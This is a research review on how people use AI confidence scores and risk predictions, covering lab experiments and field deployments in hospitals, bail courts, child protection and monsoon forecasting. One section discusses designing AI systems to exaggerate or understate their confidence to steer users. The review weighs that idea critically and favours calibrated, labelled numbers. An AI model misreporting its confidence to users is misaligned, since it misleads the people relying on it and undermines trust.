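An organisation that already uses an AI system may only need to decide whether to display a probability next to each answer. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 445 people, who classified individuals from census, credit and school records, for example by predicting whether a student would pass a class. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI system's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a probability.

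Showing people the AI system's prediction alone improved their accuracy considerably. Adding the probability improved it slightly more, though the gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Seven of the 148 people who saw the probability did better than the AI system, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its prediction.

Marusich and colleagues describe their probabilities as well calibrated, but their check doesn't establish this. They calculated a Brier score for each case and found that a score of about 0.25 separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. That is almost automatic when there are two possible answers, because the score is below 0.25 whenever the AI gives the true answer a probability above 50%, whatever its calibration. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a probability, but it doesn't show how much of that effect depended on calibration.

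Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, found a somewhat larger benefit. They asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. On their own, participants were right 36% of the time. They then saw six possible labels, ranked mainly by an image-recognition network. Half of them also saw a probability for each label, shown as a number and a coloured bar. The group with probabilities was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the group that saw only the ranking. The probabilities didn't make people significantly more confident.

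Always choosing the network's first label would have scored 59%. The probabilities may have helped simply by encouraging people to choose it more often, which would be sensible but wouldn't require much thought about uncertainty.

Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2020, as Nizri and colleagues recount, that a user has to know something the AI doesn't before the two can do much better together. Displaying the AI's confidence helped people see when to trust it, but was not enough by itself to improve their joint decisions. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the person and the AI had the same information, so the person had little to add.

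### How radiologists combined two opinions

Doctors can usually add something to an AI system's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested professional radiologists with and without an AI system's probabilities, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's probabilities did not do so consistently, even though they contained information the radiologists could have used.

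Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as separate evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

A made-up example shows what these errors do. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, so the odds before anyone looks at the X-ray are 1:9. A radiologist looks at it and puts the odds at 1:1. If she then sees the AI's probability, her final odds might be

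$$\text{her odds}\times(\text{AI's likelihood ratio})^a,$$

where $a=1$ gives the AI's evidence full weight and a smaller value gives it less. Suppose that $a$ is 0.5 for her, and that the AI has in fact already picked up everything she saw. She should then simply adopt its probability.

If the AI reports 90%, it has moved the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a likelihood ratio of 81. The decision-maker multiplies her odds of 1:1 by the square root of 81 and ends at 9:1, or 90%. This is correct only because her errors cancel out. She counted the image twice, which raised her estimate, and underweighted the AI, which lowered it.

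If the AI reports 1%, its likelihood ratio is 1/11. She multiplies her odds by the square root of that and ends at about 23%. Both errors now raise her estimate, because she counts her first impression when she shouldn't and gives the AI's correction too little weight. If further tests are worthwhile above 10%, she orders them for a patient whose real chance is 1%. So these errors can do the most harm when the doctor and the AI disagree, which is when a second opinion should be most useful.

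Telling the radiologist to trust the AI more would fix only one of the errors. In the first case, giving the AI full weight would bring her odds to 81:1, or almost 99%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both errors, it is usually better to have either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone than to show the radiologist the AI's probability. This would lose some of the benefit of having two sources but avoid combining them badly.

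### Probabilities or explanations?

An explanation might help a person notice an AI's mistake when a probability doesn't. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared explanations with probabilities on visual puzzles and on verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). They chose the items so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The visual experiment had 100 students and the verbal one had 80, in groups of 20.

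The table separates two skills that overall accuracy combines: following the AI when it is right and finding the right answer when the AI is wrong. The 57.0% figure is calculated from the other two in its row.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
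| Verbal | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Verbal | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Verbal | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people given probabilities corrected more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes as people given explanations. The difference across the four kinds of AI support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and accuracy did not differ significantly. The probabilities and explanations also came from different AI systems. An image-reasoning network supplied the probabilities, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote the explanations.

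On the verbal questions, the AI's explanations were clearly better than any other support. Participants could follow an argument in words and sometimes see where it went wrong, whereas turning a verbal explanation back into shapes and patterns is harder. ChatGPT-5's probabilities were often very high even for wrong answers, so they gave participants little warning of the AI's mistakes. This experiment shows that a good explanation can be more useful than an uninformative probability, but not how it would compare with a calibrated probability.

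Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes on the verbal questions. In a smaller experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation as well made them more confident but no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect with long explanations.

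Cohen and colleagues also applied a mechanical rule to the answers of the people who had seen probabilities for the visual puzzles. The rule used the AI's answer when its highest probability was well ahead of the second highest, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It was right 69.5% of the time, 9 percentage points more than the people themselves. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it needs a test on new data. If it holds up, the probabilities contained useful information that people didn't use, much like the AI probabilities in the radiology experiment.

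### Should an AI system exaggerate its confidence?

If people give an AI's probability too little weight, a designer could compensate by exaggerating it. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported that in several tasks, people's final answers were more accurate, and people became more confident in them, when the AI appeared more confident than it really was.

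Suppose a user starts at even odds and gives the AI's report half the proper weight ($a=0.5$). If the AI reports 90%, or odds of 9:1, she moves only to 3:1, or 75%. The AI would have to display odds of 81:1, or nearly 99%, to bring her to 90%.

The exaggeration works only for users with that habit. A colleague who takes the number at face value will believe 99% when the real chance is 90%, and will take actions that are worthwhile only above 95%. An exaggerated display is also riskier if the AI gets worse. Suppose the patient population changes, and only 70% of the cases the AI rates at 90% now turn out as predicted. The display will still show 99%. Fregosi and colleagues found that people were especially likely to accept wrong advice given with high confidence, and they warn that exaggeration might help in simple settings but do harm in demanding ones.

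Users may also notice the exaggeration. In one of Nizri's conditions, participants saw outcomes that were unrelated to the displayed probabilities. They trusted this version least, and their decisions followed its numbers significantly less than those of an otherwise similar display with real outcomes. In the dot experiment from *Learning to Trust*, people learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 rounds. An exaggerating system could therefore lose its advantage among the people who use it most. If its designer later switched to unexaggerated numbers, those users might discount them too. Participants in these experiments were never told that someone had deliberately exaggerated the confidence, so the effect of disclosure on trust is still unknown.

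Understating confidence can also be useful, at least for teaching. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures showed blast cells, immature white blood cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first practised with feedback, then saw an AI system's output after each of their own judgments, and finally worked without help. The AI was right about 94% of the time. Some participants saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for that accuracy. Others saw a calibrated version, in which more than 80% of the probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The rest saw only its yes/no classifications.

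Only the cautious probabilities improved people's own calibration. Before the AI phase, the novices who later saw these probabilities classified about 70% of the cells correctly but often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. The published components of their Brier score add up to about 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. After the AI phase, their score was about 0.22. According to the researchers' fitted curve, when these novices stated a 90% chance that a cell was a blast, they were right about two thirds of the time before the AI phase and about 77% of the time after it.

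The novices had mostly learned to be less certain in general. Those who saw probabilities showed no sign of having become better than the others at recognising difficult cells. This helps explain the result, because a system that is right 94% of the time should usually be very confident, but a beginner who is right 70% of the time should not copy that confidence. The experiment doesn't conflict with the 2022 result, since it measured what people learned within a single session, not how well they decided with the AI's help. A designer might want to exaggerate probabilities to help people with current decisions, but understate them to help people learn for later ones.

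The paper rejects secret misreporting and recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and labelling any altered one as altered. This seems right for most systems. Users differ in how much weight they give an AI and how much they already know, so an altered number suits only some of them. A calibrated number at least has the same meaning for everyone.

### Numbers, colours and track records

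*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared decimal numbers with traffic-light colours as ways to communicate uncertainty. The 104 participants matched ten customer emails to prepared replies, helped by an AI that ranked eight possible replies. For two of the emails, the AI ranked the correct reply second.

On one of these emails, the AI gave the wrong reply 0.50 and the correct one 0.24, which the traffic lights displayed as yellow and red. Of the people who saw numbers, 96% chose the correct reply, compared with 84% of those who saw colours. On the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both replies were yellow. There, 88% of the people who saw colours chose correctly, compared with 66% of those who saw numbers. Like the official probability words described earlier, the colours hid differences within each band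 and exaggerated differences at its edges. Two emails are too few to show which format is better overall, and the groups also differed on an email where the AI was right, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

More detailed displays don't seem to help either. In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues showed either a single probability or a spread of probabilities, drawn as a needle on a scale or as a set of dots. They had expected the more detailed displays to work better, but found no significant differences in accuracy. Some researchers recommend frequencies, such as "9 out of 10", because many people find percentages hard to interpret, but Markus and colleagues describe the evidence for this as inconclusive.

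Prediction sets, the lists of candidate answers that conformal prediction produces, seem to help people only in some situations. In a 2024 image-labelling experiment, Dongping Zhang, Jessica Hullman and colleagues found that on easy images people did no better with sets than with the AI's top answer or a fixed number of top answers. The sets had some advantage on images unlike the AI's training images, especially when the sets were small.

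Another approach is to show people how the AI has performed in the past. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of doing this. People made better decisions when they were told how well the AI had done on similar past cases, and this was especially helpful when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions.

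Calibration, like prediction sets, has the weakness that it holds only on average, and local track records can correct this. If a calibrated AI is right about only half of the patients with a rare skin type, a doctor who sees "90%" for one of them has no warning, but a note about the AI's record on similar cases would give her one. The designer has to decide which cases count as similar, though, and a very narrow definition leaves too few cases for a reliable figure.

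Participants made better decisions with the local record but did not report understanding the system better. A designer who chose a display by asking users how well they understood the system might therefore have rejected the best one. Trust can also be a misleading guide to which display works best. Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that a model's stated overall accuracy affected people's trust more than its confidence in individual predictions did, but showing overall accuracy did not improve decisions in the later experiment.

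### What the experiments agree on

Across the experiments, people responded to an AI's confidence, and it helped most when it was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. People with an AI rarely did much better than the AI alone. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI's confidence | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (Subramanian and colleagues) | 36% | 57% | 59% |
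| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | 25% | 60.5% | 60% |
| Verbal reasoning (Cohen and colleagues) | not measured | 47% | 60% |
| Coloured dots, AUROC 0.50 (Li and Steyvers) | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| Coloured dots, AUROC 0.99 (Li and Steyvers) | 53% | 78% | 66% |

People did much better than the AI only in the last row, where the AI's confidence almost always revealed its mistakes and people could answer more than half of the questions without help. When either condition is missing, an organisation that cares only about accuracy might do as well by accepting the AI's answers. It may still want a person to take responsibility, or to notice things that the AI's data leave out.

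These experiments provide much less evidence about calibration than about discrimination, partly because most of them counted every mistake equally. If there are two possible answers and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person with no other information should choose the more likely answer, whether the AI gives it 60% or 95%. Calibration matters more when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as for a hospital that should phone patients with a 10% chance of returning but not those with a 2% chance. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same patients, with calibrated probabilities for some participants and distorted ones for others, and charging participants 5, 20 or 50 for each attempt to prevent a return. The difference in total cost between the two groups would show how much the calibration was worth.

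## What have people done with risk scores in hospitals, courts, child protection and farming?

Statistical risk scores have reached hospital wards, courts, child protection agencies and, in 2025, 38 million Indian farmers. People in experiments read each probability because the researchers ask them to, but nurses, judges and farmers have other things to do, may receive the number too late to use it, and face the consequences of their decisions. Many of them never see a probability, because the system first converts it into an alarm or a point on a scale.

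### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Many hospitals run programs that scan patients' electronic records and alert staff when the estimated risk of sepsis passes a cut-off. Whoever sets the cut-off chooses one decision threshold for every doctor and nurse who gets the alert.

Staff have responded very differently to two of these programs. One is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. The other comes from Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic records. The TREWS figures below come from *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* and cover 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. The two accuracy figures for Epic's model come from an outside test cited in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence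 in Intensive Care Medicine*. Its response rate is for one health system in 2023 and comes from the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

| | TREWS | Epic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases that set off an alert | 82% | 33% |
| Alerts that turned out to be sepsis | 38% | 12% |
| Alerts that staff evaluated or acknowledged | 89% | 13% |

If staff respond to true and false alerts equally often, the share of sepsis patients who get a response to an alert is the system's detection rate multiplied by its response rate. That is about 73 of every 100 patients for TREWS and about 4 for Epic's model. The comparison is rough, because the hospitals and the definitions of what the models had to predict were different.

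When seven out of eight alerts are false, staff learn to dismiss them all unread, including the true one. This is called *alarm fatigue*. Under the cost-loss model, it can be a mistake, because missing a case of sepsis does far more harm than a quick look at the patient, and a 12% chance could easily justify looking. But the model assumes that every check is equally burdensome. On a busy ward, answering the twentieth alert of a shift takes a nurse away from someone who may be sicker, so each false alarm makes the next check harder to justify.

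Staff may also ignore an alert because they already suspect sepsis. According to the commentary, Epic's model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 63% when testers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These percentages look like AUROC values, for which 50% is chance, because the commentary also reports that the model missed two thirds of cases. A blood culture order is a strong sign that a doctor is worried. If a model relies on such signs, its score mostly reflects the doctor's own suspicion, and she counts that suspicion twice if she treats the score as new evidence.

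TREWS was better received partly because it was adjusted locally. At one hospital, the developers responded to clinicians' feedback by holding back each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Staff there don't see a probability for each patient, but a hospital that tracks its alerts can tell them that about 38% are real. That figure is a locally calibrated probability, but it is the same for every patient who triggers an alert.

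It is harder to tell whether the alarms save lives. In Adams and colleagues' study of more than 590,000 encounters, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. The commentary calls the study a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, classes it as a cohort study, so nobody assigned the quick responses at random. Staff may respond more slowly on overstretched wards, where patients would do worse anyway.

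Only 3 of the 11 studies in that review measured what happened to patients or their treatment. In one, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used alerts. About 14% of patients died overall, so the alerts would have prevented two or three deaths per hundred patients if they caused the whole difference.

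### Pop-ups and prompts

The same risk estimate can have a different effect if it interrupts people. Colin Walsh and colleagues tested this in a 2025 randomised trial, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, with 561 patients whom a model had flagged as at high risk of attempting suicide. For some visits, the warning popped up on the clinician's screen, and for others it was only available in the patient's record. Clinicians assessed suicide risk in person significantly more often after a pop-up than when the warning was only in the record, and more often than in the year before the trial.

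Clinicians in both groups could have seen the warning, so much of the loss with the passive version must have come from people not noticing it or not stopping for it. Making the model's probabilities more accurate would not have fixed that. But pop-ups also cause alarm fatigue, and a hospital that tried to repeat Walsh's result with twenty different models would have twenty sources of pop-ups. Because of alarm fatigue, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) studied a quieter design for an alert about heart failure drugs in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*.

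The trial measured assessments, not suicide attempts. An assessment helps only if the clinic can offer something afterwards, such as an appointment with a psychiatrist that week. If it can't, a clinician may see little point in asking. The researchers want larger trials that measure suicidal thoughts and behaviour and account for the burden of alerts and the clinics' capacity.

A prediction is easier to act on when it comes with a specific task. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) reported a trial that used predictions of death to prompt cancer doctors to talk with patients about their illness and what mattered to them. Most patients die without such a conversation, partly because doctors misjudge how long patients have left. Groups of clinicians started receiving the predictions and prompts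 at randomly chosen times, so the researchers could compare them with groups that had not yet started.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports the full results, which cover 20,506 patients. Among visits by patients with a high predicted risk of death, the share with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The share of patients who received cancer drugs such as chemotherapy near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. This is some of the best evidence that a prediction can change care, but every group received the predictions and the prompts together, so the trial can't show how much the predictions alone would have changed care.

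Doctors still recorded no conversation at about 86% of the high-risk visits. Some of these were missed opportunities, but in other cases the patient may have had the conversation at an earlier visit or may not have wanted it that day. A later trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tested prompts for clinicians, prompts for patients, and the two together against an active control. Only the combination brought an improvement, and it was marginal.

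### Points on a judge's scale

American judges often decide within days of an arrest whether a defendant can go home before trial. Many receive the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw two scores from 1 to 6, a yes/no flag for violent crime, and an overall recommendation, and was free to ignore the recommendation.

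A judge couldn't tell from a score of 4 whether the chance of missing court was 15% or 40%. In place of that probability, the judge got a recommendation based on a threshold somebody else had chosen. The judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest, and the law required the judge to consider the defendant's ties to the community.

Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Choosing at random which cases come with risk scores gets around part of this problem. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with scores and 1,000 without, and releases the same number of people in each group on a written promise to return. Because the groups were chosen at random, about the same number of defendants in each would break that promise if released. If 120 of the released defendants break it in the group with scores and 150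 in the other, the scores must have helped the judge refuse release to about 30 more defendants who would have broken it. Researchers can work this out without knowing how many such defendants there were in total.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used this kind of comparison and found that the scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. Automatically following the recommendations would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's. Only one judge took part, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, their study of child protection. Another judge might respond quite differently to the same scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the measured effect changes when judges respond more or less strongly to the scores.

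The evidence from Kentucky and Virginia covers longer periods but is not randomised. Kentucky made pretrial risk scores mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their earlier habits. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that sentencing risk scores in Virginia influenced judges, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably. One reason was that judges were often lenient towards young defendants, who tended to have high scores.

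That leniency isn't necessarily an error. Young people reoffend more often, but many judges also consider them less to blame for what they did. The score measures only the risk, so a judge may agree with the prediction and still be lenient for this reason. Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. Grimon and Mills cite research by Albright, who found that judges overriding scores in bail decisions were less lenient towards Black defendants.

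Fear of blame can also keep judges from acting on a low score. A judge may be named in the newspaper if a released defendant commits a murder, but is unlikely to hear about a harmless defendant who spends two months in jail. A judge who takes this into account will require a lower risk for release than the interests of the defendant and the public justify. A better calibrated score would not change that, but a rule making release the default below a certain score might reduce the judge's share of the responsibility.

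Judges often have information that the score lacks. At a hearing, for example, a judge might learn that the defendant has started treatment for an addiction. Judges in four Utah counties had less private information of this kind. According to *Triage Score* (2026), they made the first decision from an electronic file, without meeting the defendant. The file contained the charges, the police account, any criminal history that the judge looked up and, in randomly chosen cases, the PSA. The researchers could see everything the judge saw. If a judge departed from the score, the reason must have been something in that file or the judge's own views.

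### Child protection workers who didn't follow the score

Staff at child protection hotlines decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives them a risk score based on hundreds of items from public records, and strongly encourages them to investigate the families with the highest scores. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

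They could do this because they could still see the family's correct history in the records behind the score. Staff who saw only the number would have been unlikely to notice the fault. The same access gives people more opportunities to override a correct score for bad reasons, so the result supports keeping the records available, but it doesn't support overriding scores in general.

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score came from a model that used the family's past records to estimate the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years. The model had an AUROC of 0.76.

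The screen also displayed that chance, in the bottom-left corner. It was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The workers knew that the scale was uneven, but they seem to have discussed only the score. A team that treats 15 as three quarters of the way to the top might assume a risk much higher than 14%. The developers had trained the model on older referrals from this county and others in Colorado. Grimon and Mills confirmed that children with higher scores came to more harm during the trial, which supports the ranking but doesn't test whether the percentages were calibrated.

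The teams recorded the scores in at least 73% of the cases where scores were available. The table shows the estimated effect of having access to the scores. The first two rows cover the 3,431 children reported in the first year, and the third covers only those the county investigated.

| | No access to scores | Access to scores |
|---|---|---|
| Later hospital visits for injuries, per 100 children | 21 | 15 |
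| Children among the worst 1% on an index of harm | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Investigated children on whom workers found an injury | 6% | 11% |

The teams did not achieve this by following the scores, since they investigated no more families overall and were no more likely than before to visit children with high scores. But the children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the children whom teams without scores decided not to investigate. Families were randomly assigned to have scores, so the teams must have become better at choosing whom to visit.

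The score summarised the family's history but left out the new report. Notes from the teams' meetings suggest that, with the history condensed into a number, they paid more attention to what the caller had just said, to the other children in the home and to who had custody. A clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation even if the child has no history and a score of 1, but a score of 20 doesn't require one if the call describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect under state law. Managers had trained the workers with examples like these.

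Departures from the score were useful here because the workers had information that the score didn't include. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring an investigation above a certain score would probably not have helped, because the workers were already identifying high-scoring children who would come to little harm. The workers may also have considered how much a visit would help, which is different from how likely the child is to end up in foster care. Lin and colleagues made a similar argument about when to intervene in an AI agent's task.

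A low score may have reduced the fear of blame. Without scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children. With scores, the rates were about the same. Based on conversations after the trial, Grimon and Mills think a low score gave workers the confidence to leave such families alone. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

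The main result is also less certain than the 29% fall in injury visits might suggest. The difference in the overall harm index was only about twice its standard error, and the researchers had already registered their plan when they decided to analyse the first year's children separately. They report similar results for the full sample.

In another randomised study, staff did follow the scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors in Northampton County scores for some of 4,752 children reported for maltreatment over 14 months. When supervisors had a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities had grown. But children in foster care no longer live with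 the parents someone might report, so the drop in reports may be a less direct measure of safety than the hospital visits in Colorado.

### The odds of rain

Farmers who depend on rain must decide when to plant before they know when the steady monsoon rains will begin. If they plant after an early shower and a long dry spell follows, the crop can fail, but if they wait too long, they lose part of the season. The right choice depends on their land, their savings and whether they have irrigation, so no official can make it for them.

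In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 250 Indian villages into groups that received an early monsoon forecast, an offer of insurance or neither. Farmers who received the forecast changed the amount of land they cultivated, their choice of crops, their spending on inputs such as fertiliser, and their work outside farming. The research centre J-PAL reports that the forecast came about 40 days before the rains and would have been right about 73% of the time over the previous fifty years.

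Burlig and colleagues found that farmers who received better news than they had expected cultivated more land and bought more inputs, while those who received worse news than expected cut back. An average across all farmers could have hidden much of this, because the two responses partly cancel out.

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted weekly monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts were based on estimates, for each region, of the chance that lasting rains would begin in each of the next four weeks. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues made these estimates by combining two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records (*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, 2026).

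The researchers took unusual care to account for what farmers already know. In one region, the historical calendar gives only a 9% chance that the rains will begin in the week after 26 June, because in most years they have already begun. But a farmer on 26 June knows whether they have begun this year, and if they haven't, the chance rises to 42%. A forecast is worth sending only if it is more accurate than this updated estimate, and beyond a week or two NeuralGCM on its own was not. Its raw probabilities were also overconfident. The combined forecasts were well calibrated in tests on the years 2000 to 2024 and 1965 to 1978.

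One week ahead, the system's Brier score was about 25% better than that of a calendar-based forecast, but only about 15% better than that of the fairer benchmark, a farmer who had noticed that it was still dry. In 2025 the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The system predicted the pause, and according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), farmers had received no other forecast of it.

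Many farmers got at least one forecast too late to help them decide when to plant, however well calibrated it was. Forecasts went to 28 regions, each about 200 kilometres across. In seven of them, the first forecast arrived after lasting rains had begun, by the system's definition. In five more, one of the forecasts went out one to three days after the rains had begun.

Precision Development (2025), a partner of the ministry and a non-profit that sends farming advice by phone, tested the wording of the messages with farmers over several rounds. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that farmers liked to know the odds that a forecast would be correct. It also quotes a farmer who switched to more profitable crops because of the forecast, but one farmer's account in the organisers'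 own publicity is weak evidence about all 38 million farmers.

A randomised study in the state of Odisha could provide better evidence. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the state sent the forecasts as voice messages in 57 randomly chosen blocks (subdivisions of districts) and not in 60 others. The planned outcomes include crop choice, planting dates and how well farmers understood the probabilities. Farmers in all 117 blocks also received the ministry's text messages, so the study measures what a voice message adds to a text. If the texts alone changed many decisions, the difference between the groups will understate the effect of the forecasts.

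Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, not by whether profits rise in a particular year. In an example based on theirs, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, which happens in one year out of ten. Insurance would guarantee her 16 in a drought but leave her only 81 in a normal year, so without a forecast she doesn't buy it. Then a forecast warns her in one year out of five that the chance of drought is 50%, and correctly rules out a drought in the other four. If she buys insurance only when warned, her average income falls from 90 to 89.7, so researchers who looked only at profits would conclude that the forecast had harmed her. But she now has some income every year, and she may well think that is worth losing an average of 0.3 a year.

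Their argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast correctly. A farmer who reads a 30% chance of rain as a promise of rain might plant too early, and under the test that changed decision would count as a benefit. The test must therefore also measure comprehension, as the Odisha study does. It can also miss benefits if researchers look for changes in the wrong place. In Colorado, the number of investigations and the treatment of high-scoring children stayed the same, but which families were investigated changed.

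Some farmers understand a forecast and still can't act on it. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes how the late monsoon of 2026 shortened the sowing season for smallholders with little irrigation and weak local advice. A farmer who has bought seed on credit and has no well may have no better option than to plant when the rain comes, in which case she loses nothing by ignoring the probability. A forecast that arrived before she bought the seed would help her more than a more accurate one that arrived later.

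### Override or neglect?

When a sepsis alert isn't followed by treatment, the hospital's records may not show whether a doctor overrode it, having examined the patient and decided it was wrong, or neglected it by closing it unread. TREWS makes the difference easier to see by asking clinicians to enter an evaluation. The notes in Colorado also helped show this difference, and Grimon and Mills found no benefit where workers reported not seeing the score.

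A person can be right to override a risk score, even if the probability is correct, because she has information the model lacks, because she has a different threshold for acting, or because the action would not help. But people may also override a score just because they are tired or afraid of blame, so an organisation can't judge its staff by how often they follow the score.

A hospital can check the overridden cases as a group. Suppose it gets 100 sepsis alerts, of which 38 are real, and doctors dismiss 50 of them after examining the patients. If 19 of those 50 patients turn out to have sepsis, the doctors did no better than dismissing alerts at random, since 38% of the dismissed alerts were real, the same as for all alerts. If only 5 do, the examinations added a lot of information. This check works for sepsis because the illness usually becomes apparent whether or not the doctor acted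 on the alert, but it doesn't work for defendants whom a judge keeps in jail, because no one can observe what they would have done if released. Researchers studying those decisions therefore need randomisation.

Even in the good case, 5 of the doctors' 50 dismissals were wrong. If the hospital investigates each of the 5 as a failure and never mentions the 45 patients who avoided needless treatment, its doctors will soon learn to treat everyone who sets off the alarm.
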